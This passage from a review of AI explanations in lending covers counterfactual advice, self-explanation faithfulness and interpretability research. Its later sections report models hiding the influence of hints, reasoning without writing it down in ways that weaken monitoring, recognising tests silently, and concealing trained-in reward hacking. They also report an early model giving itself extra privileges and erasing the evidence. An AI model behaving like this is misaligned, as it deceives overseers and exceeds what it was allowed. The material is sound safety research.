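Applicants may also read too much into a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year for two years. She is assuming that exceeding the suggested values can't hurt her and that the advice will still work when she is 34, but the bank confirmed neither. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would miss the range.

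### Advice that outlasts the model

Advice such as "pay down your cards" takes months to follow, and lenders regularly retrain their models. Turbal and colleagues compared methods designed to produce counterfactuals that withstand such changes. They tested each counterfactual on a range of alternative models that performed almost as well as the original, and it passed only if it led to approval under every one.

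On lending data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 83% of the counterfactuals from T:Rex, an earlier method, passed when the researchers retrained a neural network from different random starting points. Only 1% passed when they applied random noise to the network's settings, and none passed in a third test, which made small, targeted changes to those settings. All of ElliCE's counterfactuals passed all three tests, but in the third they required changes over 80% larger than T:Rex's. On German credit data, at least 97% of every method's counterfactuals passed, so the risk varies greatly between datasets. None of these tests involved a change in the economy. Such a change could make advice fail even if it suits every model a lender might build today.

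Larger changes burden some people more than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, ran 7,020 simulations on 39 datasets. In each simulation, they trained a model on half of the data, generated advice for the people it rejected, and tested the advice on models trained on the other half. Advice that worked more often on those other models tended to direct people towards the kinds of applications that most often succeed, which usually reflect the majority's circumstances. In most settings, it also widened the gap between demographic groups in how much people had to change, with each group's change weighted by how often the model rejected its members.

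Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share the work. If a piece of advice has probability p of satisfying a randomly chosen new model, and the lender trains k equally good models, the probability that at least one of them honours the advice is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5%. The formula assumes that the lender draws the models independently and considers only one applicant. In practice, a lender uses one model for everyone, and the model that suits one applicant may not suit another. In the simulations, choosing the best of 10 models still helped, and the best of 100 helped more, but mainly where the advice already worked a moderate share of the time. Advice that usually failed continued to fail. Choosing a model also doesn't help an applicant who applies to a different lender.

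Wachter and colleagues suggest a simpler solution, in which the lender agrees by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated changes within a set period. This protects applicants better than any of the technical methods, because the agreement holds even if the model changes. The lender would bear the cost if conditions worsened in the meantime, and would have a strong reason to check its advice before sending it.

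### What people make of counterfactuals

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether counterfactuals help people. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan requests with different kinds of AI assistance. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable than other types, but made more accurate decisions with them overall. With counterfactuals, they also relied on the AI more and found the task less mentally demanding when the AI was right. Because participants acted as loan officers, the study shows that counterfactuals can help someone judge an AI's recommendation. It didn't test whether they help a refused applicant.

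In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw either no explanation, a score for each factor's importance, a counterfactual with a single value, or one with a range of values. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it. A range shows people how much a value could vary and still change the decision, which they would have to guess from a single value.

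Results for contrastive explanations in general are also mixed. In *"Good" XAI Design*, Wang, Liu and Goel (2025) studied how 87 members of the public responded to commonly recommended properties of explanations. Participants valued comprehensibility most, and the researchers concluded that contrastiveness "may have overall negative effects". They describe the study as formative, and it used everyday scenarios, so it is weak evidence about people refused a loan. But it undermines the assumption that people will welcome an explanation just because it is contrastive.

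*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 628 people, in which contrastive explanations improved people's ability to make decisions independently, compared with one-sided explanations. Their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. These explanations addressed mistakes that people were likely to make, whereas a typical counterfactual starts from what would change the model's output. This difference may explain part of the conflict in the findings, since both kinds of explanation are called "contrastive".

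### Several counterfactuals, with their limits stated

The usual answer to the problem of choice is to give people several different counterfactuals and let them pick. Wachter and colleagues recommended this from the start. Their search method can produce several solutions when run from different random starting points, and later software, such as the widely used DiCE, is designed to produce diverse ones. An applicant who can't pay down their credit cards could then see that a longer credit history would also be enough, and decide to wait.

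In the invented case, the complete set is just the three changes listed earlier. A reader who knows that correcting a problem never raises the score can also work out the lender's entire decision rule from them. The lender refuses people who have a short history, high utilisation and at least one of two other problems, a delinquency or recent inquiries, and approves everyone else. This is more useful to an applicant than the four Shapley shares.

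Many lenders want to avoid revealing their models. Barocas and colleagues argue that giving applicants more counterfactuals, or an online tool for trying out changes, would eventually expose the model, so companies that value secrecy are unlikely to do either. A model with hundreds of factors would also have far too many counterfactuals for anyone to read, so the lender would still choose which ones to show.

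Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an "explanation card" to each counterfactual, stating when it applies. They built one for a decision tree trained on German credit records. The advice to a rejected applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The card states that saving more is fine and that the applicant's housing makes no difference, but that the advice holds only if they don't open a checking account. It also warns that a new job or another dependant could change the result. Without the card, an applicant could follow the advice, also open a checking account, and be refused again.

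The card addresses a weakness identified by the theorem on informative explanations, that a single counterfactual may give no information about how a complex model treats other applications. A lender can easily calculate the limits of the advice for a small decision tree. For a complex model, the advice may hold in so small a region that the card mainly serves to warn the applicant not to rely on the advice.

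Lenders could instead change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train neural networks so that their counterfactuals resemble real cases and respect limits on what people can change. On one dataset, the method made counterfactuals between 26% and 51% less unrealistic, depending on the measure. Developers would have to train the model this way before anyone applied, whereas most of the methods above try to get good advice from a model that wasn't designed to give it.

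## Explanations a language model gives of its own answers

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and receive a reply in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a self-explanation. To get a feature attribution or a counterfactual, someone has to run a separate method on the model. Self-explanations are the kind of AI explanation that most people now encounter, and the easiest to read.

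### How a model produces a self-explanation

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. Its network processes all the text so far and gives every possible next piece a probability. A program picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model produces explanations in the same way as answers. If a loan officer asks a model why it recommended refusing a loan, the model continues a text that already contains the application, the recommendation and the officer's question.

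Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, and then to give replies that people find helpful and coherent. Both stages favour explanations that resemble what a sensible person would write, but neither checks an explanation against the computation that produced the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this makes self-explanations more plausible, because people are more likely to accept an account that fits what they already believe.

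They also argue that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer, so its account is unlikely to be real introspection. This may be too strong. When the model writes an explanation, it can reuse intermediate results from reading the application and answering, and these may contain some information about what influenced the answer. But standard training does not specifically reward the model for reporting that information correctly.

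A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Claude's account of carrying the 1, described earlier, was one such justification. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can influence it, because the network processes that reasoning when it produces the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which helps the models solve hard problems.

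A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes first. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and checking whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. When the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning is closer to a justification written in advance than to the cause of the answer.

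Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that models' accuracy shifts when a prompt requests an explanation. If a lender tests a model without asking for reasons but asks for them in use, the model may decide differently than it did in testing.

### Planting a hint

One way to test a model's explanation of its own answer is to add something to the prompt that sways the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. In some tests, the correct answer was in the same position in every worked example, and in others the prompt suggested an answer. These hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations gave other reasons.

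Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. The score is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that the reasoning is honest. When further training led models to exploit hints for higher scores, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

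Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) for those that presented an answer as the model's own earlier one. So if a lender asks a model to review its own refusal, the earlier refusal could sway the review without appearing in the reasons.

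Where the acknowledgement appears matters more to an affected person, because a refused applicant would normally see only the answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The answers may instead omit it because they are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. A keyword search is also a crude measure. Other methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

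A model can pass this test and still fail to mention influences that nobody thought to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) has a language model act as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications and searches for characteristics that shift its decisions but are largely missing from its reasoning. This is closer to what a regulator would need, because the influence comes from the application itself.

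The hint test also becomes less useful as models improve. It only works on models that hints can mislead, and hints mislead newer models less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "vanishing signal problem" and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

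### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start instead from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model says a patient probably has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. An observer should then expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has misled the observer.

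The researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions. Three were about diagnosing heart disease, diagnosing diabetes and predicting whether breast cancer would return. The others were about whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned over $50,000, how a bank's marketing campaign would turn out and what to do in a moral dilemma. For each question, they found similar cases in the same dataset, usually differing in one or two characteristics. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions.

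The model under test answered the original question and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer the altered question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Five different models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

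For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations therefore cut the error rate by 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a gain of 34.7%.

All 18 models in the study had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest version of Qwen 3 to 36.5% for a small version of Gemma 3. The table covers the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues also report how often an explanation was "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it.

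| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
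| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but performance showed no clear trend above a modest size. Making a model reason for longer helped little. The written reasoning supported the same conclusion as the explanations meant for users.

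One of the misleading explanations concerned a moral dilemma. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women and changed nothing else, it swerved, which that principle cannot explain. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

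Such cases matter for credit because one purpose of adverse action notices is to expose discrimination, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. However, they do not seem typical. In the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the altered case had a different education level or occupation, but not when it had a different race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant factors, and are not hiding social bias.

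### How much the gain shows

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it came from the model that gave the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

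But explanations from other models did nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, self-explanations produced a gain of 35.9% and other models' explanations 31.7%. Across the five families, other models' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanations. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from good general reasoning about why a model might give such an answer, with little from self-knowledge. That reasoning can be correct because models trained on similar text may weigh factors similarly.

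The gain also depends on the reader. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Without explanations, the predictors often expected an answer to change when it did not, and explanations roughly halved this error. All the predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much a loan officer or an applicant would learn.

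The gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where one version of Gemma 3 scored −30.4% because its explanations made predictions worse. None of the seven tasks was a loan or benefits decision, and a decision-maker could not assume that a model's average score applied to its own decisions.

### Highly plausible, questionably faithful

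Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical in their position paper, published five months later. They call self-explanations "highly plausible" but "questionably faithful", and cite evidence that people often find them persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. They also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, which alter a model's input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

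A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation in two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen 3 32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall from 100%, but less than half.

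Another objection is that artificial changes, such as deleting words, can produce strange inputs that a model reacts to unexpectedly. Using real cases avoids most of this problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that even removing a comma can change an answer. Mayne and colleagues tried three wordings of their prompts on one model and found no significant difference, which is reassuring but does not rule out such sensitivity elsewhere.

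The position paper sets the prediction test aside on the grounds that it is based on the ideas of faithfulness and plausibility, and so omits the strongest evidence against its sceptical view. Yet the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because self-explanations can improve predictions on average while giving the wrong reason in a particular case. An auditor who reads thousands of explanations could learn something about how a model tends to decide, but an applicant who receives only one cannot know whether it is among the 6% to 15% that would have misled every predictor.

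Herrewijnen and colleagues see uses for self-explanations, for example as arguments that a human decision-maker can weigh without treating them as a record of what the model did. A doctor might ask for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then choose one. The researchers add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so a person who wants a different decision cannot safely rely on a questionable explanation to learn what to change.

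### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve a problem without it, because the written steps are then part of how the model got the answer. But models need to write down less than they used to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text also tend to be better at reasoning without written steps.

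The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found the same trend when testing new models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. The institute's researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

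The research is mainly about catching AI systems that misbehave, but the finding also matters for explanations. Deciding on an ordinary loan application takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a current model could probably do it without writing anything first. If it does write three paragraphs of reasoning before deciding, a reader can't assume that the decision depended on that reasoning.

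Models may also be gaining more control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated their lack of control as reassuring. The company's November study found that some kinds of training can increase that control.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more consistent with its answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that did this by rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. Such reasoning is more useful for predicting what the model will do, but it could still be a rationalisation that always matches the answer.

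### When another system made the decision

In many loan and benefits decisions, a scoring model or a set of rules would make the decision, and a language model would only turn the result into a letter. The letter reads like a self-explanation but isn't one. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which examines this use in credit, warns that fluent text can make an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

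A correct reason may still be of little use to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family who apply for US public housing but have too many assets and already own a suitable home, either of which is enough to disqualify them. A language model that had the rules and the application wrote, correctly, that their assets exceeded the limit. If the family reduced their assets below the limit and applied again, they would be refused because of the home.

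Arunkumar tests for this by finding every smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal. Let each such set be R, and let C be the facts named in the explanation that the person could change. Changing those facts can lead to approval only if

C and R have at least one fact in common, for every R

In the invented loan case, two sets of factors each guarantee a refusal. Both include short history and high utilisation, and one adds the delinquency while the other adds the inquiries. A letter that names only the utilisation passes the test because utilisation is in both sets, but a letter that names only the delinquency fails because the delinquency is in only one.

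Arunkumar had 20 language models explain why applications were refused under seven sets of rules, three of them for US benefits. An explanation passed the test if some change to the facts it named would lead to approval, which is a lenient standard. When a refusal had more than one reason, the strongest commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest models 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. When 13 of the models wrote to the applicant directly, following their advice exactly as written led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

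Other language models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, but these ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying which explanations would help. A strong model did much better when asked to judge whether acting on the explanation would work.

The most effective remedy was to calculate every reason first and give the list to the language model. Three small models then passed the test 95% of the time on average. One larger model's pass rate on the public housing refusals fell from 100% to 15% when it had no access to the rules. The quality of a letter therefore depends on the information the decision-maker supplies. The cases were synthetic and evenly spread over all possible combinations of facts, so these rates don't show how often real applicants get bad advice.

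### When the language model made the decision

If the language model makes the decision, or recommends one that staff normally follow, there is no separate list of reasons to check the letter against. Suppose a lender gives the invented applicant's file to a language model, which recommends refusal and cites the past delinquency in the letter. The letter is good evidence that the model can argue acceptably for refusal from this file. It is weaker evidence that the delinquency influenced the recommendation, and weaker still that nothing else did.

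Some claims in a language model's explanation are easy to check. An applicant told that their file lacks proof of income can look in the file. This is worth doing because such claims can be false. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small language models that chose between short profiles to answer factual questions. When the models' stated reason for rejecting a profile was that it lacked a specific fact, the profile contained that fact about 32% of the time.

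It is harder to establish whether a claim influenced the decision, but the lender can test this by changing the file and running the model again. Rastogi ran this kind of test by adding the fact the model had said was missing. In one run with three models, the added fact made the models switch to the option they had rejected more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. When only one of the two additions caused a switch, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. The result did not recur with three other models, or when there were six options. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had just criticised than in one it had not mentioned. A lender running such a test therefore also needs to try an irrelevant change, or it might mistake the effect of editing the file at all for the effect of the stated reason.

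The lender would also have to run each version several times, because the answers can vary, and test changes to more than one factor at a time. If the language model weighed the file like the invented points table, removing only the delinquency would still lead to a refusal, even though the delinquency had counted against the applicant. The applicant usually can't run any of these tests, because the lender controls the model, the instructions it receives and the rest of the file.

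## Explanations from inside the network

Standard training does little to make a language model's explanation of an answer match the computation that produced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore examine the computation directly. They record the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer, then try to work out what the numbers represent and how they lead to the output. This requires access to the network's internal settings, which a lender that rents a commercial language model usually doesn't have.

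### Features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. Neurons are the obvious units to study, but a typical neuron responds to many seemingly unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to networks representing more concepts than they have neurons.

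Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that track a single concept. If we treat a list of activations as the coordinates of a point, a feature is a direction, and the point lies further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. To find features, researchers train a second network to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of possible features, using only a few at a time. The best-known tool of this type is the sparse autoencoder. Its training doesn't require the features to mean anything to people, so researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and then label it.

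Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related tool with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Some features tracked specific words, while others tracked sentiments, plans or steps in reasoning.

### Tracing one answer

The researchers gave Claude the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. To find out, they built a replacement model that used features in place of Claude's neurons. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of other features and the likelihood of the final answer. They drew the results as an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their effects as arrows. They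 removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. A circuit is a set of connected features that produces a behaviour.

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these two paths make the model more likely to answer "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step also contributes.

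The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested that hypothesis by changing the features' activity in Claude itself.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weakened, and Claude named other state capitals |
| Suppressed the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weakened, but the "Texas" features barely changed |
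| Suppressed the "say a capital" features | Claude continued with words that were not capitals |
| Replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features | Claude answered "Sacramento" |

The last result is especially convincing because the researchers took the California features from a separate prompt about Oakland, and the graph implied what the new answer should be. Changes in Claude's answers are also better evidence than changes in its other features, because the intervention method holds part of the network fixed, so some effects on features match the graph automatically.

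The features never reproduce Claude's activations exactly. The researchers put whatever is missing into "error nodes", which can influence the answer but which nobody can interpret. The size of this missing part varies from prompt to prompt. The graph also doesn't explain Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. If a language model refused a loan application, such a graph might show that information about a past delinquency reached the answer, but not why the model attended to the delinquency.

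Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph may not meet Barez and colleagues' standard for a faithful explanation, because a causally important factor might be hidden in an error node.

A further problem is that different computations can produce the same outputs. In the invented loan case, a short credit history and high card utilisation add 4 points only when both are present. One network might check for both in a single step. Another might add 2 points for each, then subtract 2 if only one is present.

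| Short history | High utilisation | Network that checks for both | Network that adds, then subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Nobody could tell these networks apart by comparing applications with scores. An intervention could distinguish them, but only with the right applicant. Switching off the subtraction would add 2 points for someone with high utilisation alone, but would change nothing for the refused applicant, who has both problems. The replacement model in the Claude study has to approximate the original's activations as well as its outputs, which narrows the range of possible mechanisms, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the multi-step paths in their graphs may not exist in Claude.

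### Turning activations into English

Graphs are also slow to read. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that produces readable text instead.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one point in a text and writes four or five short descriptions of them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the descriptions and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as follows:

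fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions were no better than guessing the mean. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so translation into English and back lost 20% to 40% of the variation.

Training the verbaliser for reconstruction does not by itself make its text readable. In some early experiments, the text gradually became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

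Some of the descriptions led to findings that the researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

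In another experiment, researchers edited a description of a model's activations so that it predicted a rhyme ending in "mouse" instead of "rabbit", then rebuilt the activations from both versions. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activations, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

They also checked whether Opus 4.6 could recognise a test without mentioning it. They flagged a conversation if any of 50 descriptions, taken from random points in the model's replies, referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

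The method has serious weaknesses, many of which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur at neighbouring points in the text, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's processing are harder to check. Since the verbaliser is a full language model, it could also infer things that the activations don't contain.

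The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (pieces of text) for every token it describes, so covering a whole conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic was less cautious than its researchers. Its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

### Identifying a state and explaining it

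Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activations. The description could still be wrong about what those activations do. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case deleting the second would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt activations.

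In a loan decision, the first part might mention a past delinquency and the second might say that the delinquency caused the refusal. The applicant needs to know whether the second part is true, but the score does not guarantee that it is.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how false claims affect reconstruction by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the score measures closeness, because a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike. This inference is a little hasty, since a false claim about a particular Korean chronicle still conveys the true information that the text is about Korean history. Their stronger point is that every claim in the test was about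 the text, so the test could not show whether the score favours true claims about what the model was doing.

The developers confirmed each of their case studies by another method, and Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that they don't rely on the score alone. The disagreement is about cases where an independent check is hard to find, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and the share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but it might represent only that a prompt looks artificial.

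They propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it. Researchers would then test a sample of the explanations by intervening on the model, much as in the rhyme experiment, and label the rest as hypotheses. In July, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) had already questioned how much researchers can learn about individual claims from the reconstruction score.

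*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a follow-up study from November with a co-author from Anthropic, provides relevant evidence, though it is not framed as a reply. Bazzani and Mossing worked with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In a short final phase of training, they had another language model reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text, but doing the same throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method does not directly address Šekrst and Geld's objection, which concerns claims that cannot be checked against the text.

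Bazzani and Mossing also found that the descriptions could become less useful even as reconstruction improved. Those from later in training revealed less about how the model solved maths problems and about when a book was written. Information that helps an auditor may do little to help rebuild the activations, so further training can replace it.

One of their tests resembles a question a refused applicant might ask. They showed the model 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, a judge had to decide from a description of its activations whether the mark had caused the error. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not during the remaining 400, and no change to the method improved it further.

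*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests the same ability more broadly. A language model had to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but this did not help. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases, according to an automated judge. Applicants are asking for this kind of prediction when they want to know whether a different application would have succeeded.

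### Finding hidden objectives

The same kinds of tools do help auditors who are looking for something unusual in a model. In the clearest demonstration, Anthropic researchers deliberately corrupted a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this.

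Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. The agent could succeed with only a natural language autoencoder and the ability to talk to the model. In a typical success, it noticed an odd habit, such as chocolate in an unlikely recipe, and found descriptions of the habit as a known bias of reward models. The invented documents were not in the autoencoder's training data, and the agent couldn't search them.

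Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In earlier work, agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it did not.

The success of natural language autoencoders had limits too. It depended on which layer they read, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The autoencoder also provided no benefit when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, because the agent did well without it. Finally, the researchers could check the agent's answer because they had planted the objective themselves, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model would have no known answer to compare it with.

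Auditors have nonetheless used the method on models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Bazzani and Mossing cite an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

Simpler tools can also work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons, which can be used without additional training, helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in modified models. The neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

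These successes are consistent with the failure to predict the effect of an edit. An auditor can use a phrase such as "reward model bias" to decide where to look, even if many other descriptions are wrong, and can then test the idea in hundreds of conversations. A refused applicant, by contrast, would receive only one claim about one decision.
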